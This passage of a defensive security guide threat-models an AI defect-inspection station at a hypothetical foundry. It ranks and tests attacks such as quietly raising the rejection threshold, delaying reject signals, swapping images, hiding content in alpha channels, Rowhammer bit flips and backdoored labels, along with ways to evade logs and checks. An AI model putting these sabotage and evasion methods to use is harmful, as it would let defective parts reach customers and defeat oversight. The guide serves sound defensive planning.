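| Stored record | Hiding any of the above | Low | A copy on a second machine |

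### Raising the threshold

Suppose that the scores of the foundry's defective castings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.083. Good castings average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.086. The station then misses this share of defects:

share missed = Φ((threshold − 0.67) ÷ 0.083)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At the production threshold of 0.50, z is −2.05 and the station misses 2% of defects. At 0.60, z is −0.84 and it misses 20%.

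| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes per shift | 6 | 21 | 58 |
| False rejects per shift | 141 | 26 | 3 |
| Castings in the reject bin | 423 | 293 | 233 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Cost of errors | €14,820 | €42,520 | €116,060 |

Someone at the inspection computer can let 52 more defective castings through in a shift by raising one number, the rejection threshold, without altering any image. To do the same with oil, a supplier would have to find a smear that works and apply it to at least 52 castings. The higher threshold looks like an improvement because accuracy rises and the crew stops finding good castings in the reject bin. The main warning sign is that the bin holds 45% fewer castings.

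A higher threshold is less useful to a supplier who needs 40 particular cracked castings to pass, since only about eight of them would pass at 0.60. About 38 would pass at 0.80, but the bin would hold only 17 castings at the end of the shift. But if the 40 castings arrive together, a technician working with the supplier could set the threshold to 0.80 for only the 80 seconds they take to move past the camera. The shift's totals would then look almost normal.

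### Product settings, masks and the reject signal

Suppose the line also makes counterweights, in which small holes don't matter. An operator who selects "counterweight" while pump housings are on the conveyor applies the looser rules to the housings, and the log shows only a routine change of product.

Someone could make the same change in the production database, because the foundry's station reads part numbers from it. Trend Micro's *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems* describes the security company's tests on a laboratory line in Milan that makes toy mobile phones. The rest of the line relied on the production database, so changing a value there could cause defects in the toys. A value outside the permitted range stopped production. These changes affected manufacturing, so they are only indirect evidence about inspection.

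If each pixel covers 0.2 mm, moving one edge of the preprocessing mask by 40 pixels hides an 8 mm wide strip of the casting. The station would still reject a reference casting with a crack in the middle, so the foundry also needs reference castings with cracks near each edge.

A technician could also make the inspection computer send each reject signal two seconds late. The gate would then remove the casting behind each one that the model rejected. It would still remove 423 castings a shift, but only eight or nine of them would be defective, and about 280 defective castings would reach the customer. Counting the castings in the bin wouldn't reveal the delay, but running a reference casting would, as long as somebody watches where it lands instead of relying on the screen.

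The technician needs little skill to replace the model file with an old version that has a known weakness. The inspection computer may still report the correct hash, because the technician also controls the program that reports it. An engineer should therefore read the disk on a different computer and compute the hash there.

### Changing the record afterwards

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Warning Letter 320-25-52* (2025) describes a parallel case in drug testing. Inspectors found that analysts at International Laboratories Corp, a drug manufacturer in Thailand, had administrator rights on the instruments that measure what a drug contains. The analysts could alter or delete data, files and folders, including the date and time of tests.

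The inspectors found many deleted raw data files. The laboratory manager also told them that the company had fabricated several investigations, and a senior quality manager confirmed that staff did this to prepare for the inspection. The letter is evidence of actual misconduct in those cases. It is also evidence that someone could have changed the time of a test, though FDA doesn't allege that anyone did. The letter concerns laboratory instruments, but a technician who administers the foundry's station has the same opportunity. They could raise the threshold at ten in the evening, restore it at five in the morning and delete both log entries.

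One defence is to link the log entries so that each hash depends on the one before:

hash of entry n = hash(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. An administrator could recompute them all, so the second machine that keeps a copy of the log should receive each hash immediately and add its own timestamp. This protects entries after the station has written them, but it can't correct an entry that was false from the start.

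Logs may also record an intruder's actions under an innocent person's name. Nozomi Networks found that the software for the Cognex camera always encrypted passwords with the same key, so someone on the same network could record a login and replay it later.

### Replacing the picture

Someone with maintenance access can also change the picture between the camera and the model. In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) call attacks inserted into the digital pipeline "injection attacks". They studied traffic signs, but the term also fits attacks inside an inspection computer. The faint computed patterns from the research literature become practical there.

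More simply, the same attacker could give the model an old picture of a good casting whenever a cracked one arrives, much as the Daihatsu tester swapped in data from a rehearsal. This requires some programming but no knowledge of the model.

One advantage of a computed pattern over an old picture is that the stored image still shows the right casting, including its batch mark. If the customer returns the casting, an investigator will find a matching picture and may conclude that the model missed the crack. Technical attacks therefore still matter when the attacker needs particular castings to pass and expects somebody to examine the records.

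Camera noise makes any two photographs slightly different, so exact duplicates in the archive suggest that someone has reused a picture. An attacker can hide the reuse by adding noise, but would find it harder to fake a picture of something unpredictable, such as a tag on which the quality manager has just written a random number. If the number appears in the stored picture, the station stored a live image, although the model may still have received a different one.

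### Hidden transparency channels

Some image files contain a fourth channel, called alpha, which sets how transparent each pixel is. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System for Internal and External Thread Defect* (2025) reports that alterations using this channel reduced the share of screw-thread defects a detector found from 95.8% to 12.8%. The detector's mAP@0.5, a score for both finding and locating defects, fell from 0.969 to 0.027.

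The paper asserts that most industrial vision models accept the fourth channel. But in *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) checked 100 general-purpose vision systems and found that 98 discarded the channel and the other two put a plain background behind the picture. If the software discards the channel, nothing hidden there can affect the model.

Discarding it creates a different problem, because an ordinary image viewer does use the channel:

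displayed brightness = alpha × stored brightness + (1 − alpha) × background brightness

Suppose a dark pixel has a value of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an alpha (opacity) of 0.5. On a white background, a person sees 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, which is light grey, but the model receives 0.2. Xia and Chen used this difference to make grey pictures that people and models interpret differently. At the foundry, someone could use such a file to show a labeller one casting and train the model on another.

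Neither result shows how the foundry's own software behaves. Many industrial cameras send pixels without a transparency (alpha) channel, so the risk arises mainly where software loads files such as PNGs from a folder. An engineer can test the software by saving copies of one picture with different alpha channels and comparing their scores. If the scores differ, the software should remove the alpha channel before anyone labels the picture and before it reaches the model.

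### Flipping bits in the graphics card

A more elaborate attack changes the model in memory but not the file on disk. Many computers run neural networks on a graphics processor (GPU), whose memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory in quick succession can drain charge from nearby rows until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate Nvidia graphics card, the A6000. They spent about 30 hours on each of four sections of its memory and found eight bits they could flip. They found none on two other GPUs.

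Flipping a single bit can be enough to ruin a model. In the 16-bit format used in the attack, flipping the most important bit of a small parameter multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The most damaging flips cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 80% to below 0.1%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

At the foundry, such a flip would probably make the station pass or reject nearly everything, and the crew would soon see an empty or overflowing reject bin. The attack is so better suited to stopping the line than to letting one kind of crack through. Sending one good and one defective reference casting through the station would probably reveal the flip, but checking the model file wouldn't.

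GPUHammer required the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the victim's model. It also required error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, to be turned off. Strangers may share a GPU in a cloud data centre, but an offline inspection computer normally runs only its owner's software. An attacker would first have to get a program onto it, and anyone with maintenance access could change the threshold in less time.

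Rowhammer matters more if someone can start programs but isn't an administrator, such as an operator whose account isn't limited to the inspection screen. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary user's program could take full control of a computer, even one that doesn't serve several customers. It also assumed that error correction was off.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then overcame error correction on the A6000. With error correction switched on, they caused about one GPU crash an hour and showed that a program could still gain full control. Nvidia has since updated its guidance, according to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to security contacts at research computing sites. The foundry should check that guidance if it uses an affected card. It should also stop operator accounts from starting other programs.

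### Checks that don't rely on the computer

An image-robustness score can't detect most of these changes. The AUROC, for example, depends only on how the castings' scores rank, so in the threshold example it stays at 99.9% when the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would let 58 defective castings through even if the model resisted every faint pattern in the literature.

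Reference castings test the whole path from the lens to the reject bin, but the foundry has to choose ones that score close to the threshold. A casting with a large crack might score 0.85 and fail whether the threshold is 0.50 or 0.60. One that reliably scores about 0.55 fails at 0.50 and passes at 0.60, so sending it through once reveals the change. A good casting that scores about 0.45 reveals a lowered threshold in the same way.

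Ten defective castings chosen at random would be a worse test. At a threshold of 0.60, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But at 0.50 the chance is still 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the crew would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

The foundry should send the castings through at irregular times and under every part type in use. It should also vary which castings it uses, because an administrator could program the station to recognise a familiar one and reject it.

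Even irregular checks would probably miss a threshold that someone raised for only 80 seconds. To catch this, the station can send every picture, as the camera takes it, to a second computer that runs the shift's pictures through the approved model and settings. At 50 pictures a second, all 14,400 take less than five minutes. If someone had kept the threshold at 0.60 for the whole shift, the second computer would reject about 52 castings that the station had passed. It wouldn't detect a late reject signal, or a picture that someone had replaced before the station sent it.

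All these checks fail if one person controls them. The foundry could let the technician make changes and have the quality manager approve them and keep the reference castings. Someone in the IT department could be in charge of the second computer and the log. Trend Micro recommends separating privileges and regularly checking software for alterations.

An engineer can test the arrangement by making each change in the table without warning the people who run the checks, while the foundry holds back every casting from the line. The engineer then records who noticed and how long it took. If nobody notices a threshold of 0.60 for two shifts, a real attacker could have caused about 104 extra defective castings to ship.

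## How do these assumptions decide which attacks to test?

The foundry could test oiled castings, tilted lamps, wrong labels, planted triggers, secret changes to the threshold and much else, but each test takes castings, staff and time off the line. It can choose between them in five steps:

1. Write each scenario as an actor, a goal, the actor's access, what they know and how long they have. For example: "The casting supplier wants 40 cracked castings to pass. It can alter their surfaces, it learns which castings come back, and it has one delivery a week."
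2. Drop the scenario if somebody has verified that the actor lacks the access it needs.
3. Ask whether the same actor has a cheaper, equally quiet route to the same goal. If so, deal with the cheaper route first.
4. Rank the remaining scenarios by likelihood and loss.
5. Choose a test for each one, and decide in advance which result counts as a pass.

A scenario should describe the attacker's knowledge in plain words, because researchers use the standard terms inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning. One paper used "gray-box" for an attacker who knew almost everything about the model except its training data, and another used "white-box" for the same knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating what the attacker knows about each component of the system. For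 a thief with an old backup, the foundry could write "knows last year's parameters and threshold, but not how the lamp is set now".

The scenario should also state what the attacker learns from a failed attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers, and a blocked spammer typically can't tell which one stopped them. A supplier whose casting is returned is in a similar position, because the model, a rule about marks or a person could have rejected it.

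In step 2, "verified" means somebody checked and recorded the date. The foundry can use the cable and traffic checks to confirm that the station has no route to the internet, but it can't confirm that a supplier doesn't know which neural network the integrator started from. It can therefore drop a scenario when it has verified that the attacker lacks the necessary access, but not when it only assumes the attacker lacks the knowledge.

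### When an attack pays

How likely an attack is depends partly on whether it is worth the attacker's trouble. Somebody who acts for profit will attack if:

chance of success × gain > cost + chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose the supplier has to refund €150 for each cracked casting that comes back, so getting all 40 accepted is worth €6,000. In the foundry's invented test results, an attacker with a homemade surrogate got 11 of 49 castings through, or 22%, so the supplier can expect to gain about €1,350. If preparing the castings costs €500 and getting caught would cost the supplier a contract worth €100,000, the attack pays only if the chance of being caught is below:

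(€1,350 − €500) ÷ €100,000 = 0.85%

Nobody at the foundry could estimate the supplier's chance of being caught to within a factor of ten. The attack's success rate is also uncertain, and its range of 13% to 36% puts the break-even chance of being caught between 0.3% and 1.7%. The supplier doesn't know these numbers either and will act on a guess.

Failed attempts also leave evidence. At a 22% success rate, about 31 of the 40 oiled castings would end up in the reject bin, where someone may notice the oil and look into it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to machine learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they report that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component thoroughly, and suggest that a system should stop giving answers after several wrong inputs. Similarly, the foundry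 could hold back a whole delivery after the station rejects three oily castings from it.

The formula fits a supplier better than an insider. In most of the Nidec cases, staff gained nothing personally and acted under pressure from targets and deadlines. Their "gain" in the formula was probably relief from that pressure, and the penalty may have seemed remote after years without consequences. These values are hard to estimate, as they are for a saboteur with a grudge.

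The formula helps the foundry compare defences, though it won't give a probability. Storing the batch number with every image raises the chance of catching the attacker, and removing the scores from the operator's screen makes the attack harder to carry out.

The foundry has to work out its own loss separately. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against assuming that a defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. If all 40 cracked castings pass, the supplier gains €6,000, but the foundry loses €80,000 at its assumed €2,000 per escape. The likelihood of the attack depends on the supplier's gain, but the foundry must also consider its own loss when ranking the attack.

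### Why the cheaper route comes first

The reason for Step 3 is that an attacker who can reach a goal in several ways will usually pick the easiest, so blocking a harder way achieves little while an easier one stays open.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence in a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise company logos. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool a model, and studied how each worked. The most common methods were changing the style of the company name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). These methods need no knowledge of the model's parameters. In the foundry, a smeared lens would have a similar effect to blurring a logo.

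Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reach a similar conclusion from the defender's side in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. In their example, an attacker who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis would need considerably more effort to alter the scan unnoticed so that a model misreads it than to alter the medical record. Similarly, computing a faint pattern for each picture would be much more work for the foundry's technician than raising the threshold.

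The rule applies only if the easier route is available to the same actor and is just as hard to detect. A supplier can't raise the threshold, so a technician's ability to do so is no reason to skip the test with oiled castings. A technician who expects an investigation might still choose the computed pattern, because it leaves fewer traces.

Raff and colleagues also ask when a company needs a robust model, meaning one that attacks can't easily fool but that usually makes more ordinary errors. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and none fools the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is then worth having only if:

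accuracy it gives up < share of inputs that are attacks × accuracy of the normal model

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, it can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. The foundry's errors differ in cost, but it can make the same comparison in euros. If one delivery of 40 cracked castings gets through each year, the €80,000 loss averages €320 a shift over 250 shifts, which is the cost of 16 false rejects. The station already rejects 141 good castings a shift, so a robust model that rejected more than 157 good castings a shift would cost more than it saved, even before the cost of extra training.

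Raff and colleagues' reasoning is more useful to the foundry than their ratings of particular attacks. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical, and evasion by an attacker who knows everything as impractical. In the version published in 2025, they stress that the ratings describe an average company and may not fit a specific one. The foundry is an exception because an operator with an override button can create wrong labels in the normal course of work, and the technician already has the parameters.

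### What the missing cases don't prove

The lack of known attacks could mean that nobody detects them. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of over 1,600 AI failures, they found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Their phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any computed attack that produced a confident wrong answer. In a conference talk with the same title as their paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." In the paper, they concede that it is extremely difficult to prove how an attacker made a given page.

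Attacks that take a lot of effort can also become easier. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without an obvious signature took more resources than the computation. Booz Allen's tests suggest that AI can now do much of that engineering. Raff and colleagues also accept that if a company only improves its ordinary security, an attack on the model will eventually be the easiest route left.

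These objections are a good reason not to exclude an attack permanently just because nobody has reported it. They are a much weaker reason to change the order in which attacks are tested. Even if computing a pattern took no effort, the technician would still find it easier to change one number. Easier computation matters more for the supplier, who can't change the threshold and whose best option may be a better-placed smear.

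Later research supports parts of both positions. Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they studied could apply to systems in use, but that few outsiders have the access research often assumes. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested network intrusion detectors against an attacker with full knowledge, although they called such access "highly unrealistic". They chose this attacker because a defence that withstands the worst case should also hold up in more realistic ones.

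The foundry can save time by starting with a tester who has the current model. If the station withstands that tester's attacks, there is little need to repeat the test with someone who knows less, as long as the allowed changes to the castings stay the same.

### The foundry's plan

The plan below lists ten scenarios for the imaginary foundry after it has removed the forgotten mobile router. "Cover" means that the foundry relies on another control instead of testing the attack.

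| Actor and goal | Access, knowledge and time | Decision | Reason | Test or control, with pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier hides cracks with oil, placed by eye | Part; learns which castings come back; every delivery | Test now | The supplier has no easier way to change a verdict | 60 oiled castings, no escapes |
| Supplier uses a surrogate to decide where to put the oil | Part; has to guess the network; months to prepare | Cover | Placing the oil by eye is cheaper and just as quiet | Batch number stored with every image; a delivery is held after three oily rejects |
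| Operator loosens a tolerance to meet a quota | Operator; knows the screen; until someone resets it | Test now | It needs no skill and resembles known misconduct | Ten unannounced changes, all noticed within the shift |
| Technician raises the threshold for one delivery | Maintenance; knows everything; 80 seconds | Test now | It is the technician's cheapest way to pass chosen castings | Ten unannounced changes, all reported by the second computer |
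| Technician adds faint patterns to image files | Maintenance; knows everything; months | Cover | Changing the threshold is easier | Second computer gets its pictures straight from the camera |
| Saboteur dims or tilts the lamp | Station; knows nothing about the model; one night | Test now | It takes a screwdriver and looks like wear | 200 combinations of settings; no extra escapes without an alarm |
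| Operator overrides one kind of crack to "good" | Operator; knows that overrides become labels; weeks | Cover | Checking the overrides is quicker than training poisoned models | Second person confirms every override |
| Labelling contractor plants a backdoor and a parts handler shows the trigger | Supply and part; knows the training data; months | Test now | It is quieter than plain mislabelling, which the held-out castings should reveal | 60 cracked castings with chalk, paint or stickers, no escapes |
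| Thief reads the parameters from the chip | Possession; has a laboratory; weeks | Exclude | Copying a backup takes minutes | None for the chip; the foundry locks up the backups |
| Stranger sends pictures to the model over the internet | None | Exclude | The check on 1 December found no route | Repeat the check when the entry expires |

The table has no row for a saboteur who unplugs the wire to the reject gate, because every casting would obviously pass. After the foundry changes the gate to reject by default, it should unplug the wire once to check that the gate rejects every casting.

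Rough estimates of expected loss decide the order of the tests. Suppose the foundry gives both the operator's looser tolerance and the supplier's oil a 10% chance of happening in a year. If the looser tolerance did as much damage as a threshold of 0.60, it would cost about €1 million over the ten shifts before the first complaint, an expected loss of €100,000 a year. Letting through nine castings from one oiled delivery would cost €18,000, an expected loss of €1,800 a year. The probabilities are guesses, but the oil would have to be more than 50 times as likely as the looser tolerance to be tested first.

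The foundry excludes some attacks because of a weakness it intends to fix. For example, it leaves out the attack on the chip because an unlocked backup is easier to copy. Once it locks up the backups and encrypts the disk, that reason no longer applies. The attack may still be too slow and incomplete to worry about, but the foundry then needs to record that as the new reason.

### Two changes to the assumptions

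If the integrator persuades the foundry to allow repairs over the internet, the last row of the table changes from "exclude" to "test now", because anyone who steals the integrator's login could reach the station while the connection is open. With maintenance rights, they could copy a 40-megabyte model in 32 seconds at 10 megabits per second, so they probably wouldn't bother to send it thousands of pictures.

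The new test is to try to connect from outside without approval from somebody on site, with and without the integrator's real password. The foundry could require that every such attempt fails, and that each approved session is recorded and closes after two hours.

The change also affects other rows. Many more people could now raise the threshold, which makes that scenario more likely, and the second computer must not be reachable through the same connection. A supplier could buy a stolen copy of the current model, so the tester who oils the castings should have a copy too. In the foundry's invented results, giving the tester a copy raised the number of castings that got through from 11 to 40 out of 49.

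Suppose instead that the integrator's brochure names the public network it uses. A supplier no longer has to guess which network to download for its surrogate, so the second row changes from "cover" to "test now". The tester builds a surrogate from that network and photographs of the supplier's castings, uses it to decide where to put the oil, and compares the results with those from oil placed by eye.

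This change is smaller than the first. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. At a 33% success rate, the supplier's expected gain rises from €1,350 to €1,980, and the attack is profitable if the chance of being caught is below about 1.5%, up from 0.85%. The rows for the operator, the technician and the lamp stay the same.

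The foundry can't make the name secret again once suppliers know it. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining regularly, for example every quarter, so that attacks on the old model stop working. But similar models often share weaknesses, and every retraining gives someone another chance to corrupt the labels. The foundry also could never verify that the name was secret, so a cautious foundry would run the surrogate test from the start.

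### How many castings does a test need?

The main result of each attack test is the escape rate at the production threshold, reported alongside false rejects. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would stop some attacked castings but raise false rejects from 141 to about 570 a shift.

Even if no attacked casting escapes, the true escape rate may be above zero. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a perfect result only 5% of the time:

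(1 − escape rate)ⁿ = 0.05

Here n is the number of castings. Dividing three by n gives a good estimate of the answer, which is about 1% for 300 castings. The last column assumes that finding and applying each alteration takes ten minutes.

| Attacked castings, none of which escaped | Highest plausible escape rate | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 4 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |

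If one of the 300 escapes, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 475 castings with only one escape to bring it back to 1%. The foundry should set the number of castings before testing, because a tester who keeps adding castings until the result looks good will eventually get a pass by luck.

The pass mark can be based on the attacker's expected profit. With a gain of €6,000 and a cost of €500, the supplier's attack loses money if it succeeds less than 8.3% of the time, even if nobody catches the supplier. Sixty castings without an escape are therefore enough for that scenario. A maker of brake parts, for whom a single escape could kill someone, would want at least 300.

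The 300 castings must also be independent, so repeat runs don't count, and neither do 300 castings with the same crack from the same damaged mould. Even with independent castings, the limit applies only to similar castings and to attackers no better than this tester.

The foundry can find enough defective castings quickly, because the station rejects about 282 castings every shift. If one in ten of these has a crack, the foundry can collect 300 cracked castings in 11 shifts.

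Tests of whether people notice a change also need repeating. If staff notice ten out of ten unannounced changes, they could still be missing up to 26% of such changes.

The tester should record working hours as well as the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past seven detectors. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but submitted its last entry on day 42. A single person came third with 608 queries and had finished by day 12. The winners' attack looks easier if only queries are counted, but it probably took much more work. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, but it automated them.

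### When to reopen the threat model

Each decision in the plan depends on facts that can change. The foundry should go back to the affected rows after any of these events:

- The integrator retrains the model, changes the preprocessing or starts from a different public network.
- Someone replaces the camera, lens, lamp, holder or inspection computer.
- The foundry opens a connection, changes the firewall or finds an unlogged USB drive.
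- A computer, disk or backup goes missing, or somebody with a copy of the model leaves the integrator.
- The foundry takes on a new supplier, part type or labelling contractor.
- A customer returns a casting whose defect is plainly visible in the stored picture.
- The foundry closes a cheap route that was the reason for leaving out an expensive one.
- Researchers publish a much cheaper attack on the same network or hardware.
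- The cost of an escape changes, for instance because a customer starts using the castings in brakes.

Even if none of these happens, the plan should have an expiry date. A year is reasonable for most rows, but the offline assumption needs rechecking after every service visit.

### What EU law requires

EU law places most of the duties for such a station on the companies that make or sell it. The Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, covers most products that connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses under it since 11 September 2026, and its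 other main duties, including secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but its strictest rules, which concern high-risk systems, apply later. Sorting castings isn't on its list of high-risk uses, although a station could still qualify as a safety component of a machine. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that AI used only for purposes such as efficiency generally isn't a safety component, but can be one if its failure endangers people or property. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, so the high-risk requirements for machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation, in acts that the European Commission must adopt in time to apply from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into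 Force Today* (2026) explains that the foundry already has one duty under the AI Act, to take measures that support AI literacy among the staff who operate the station.
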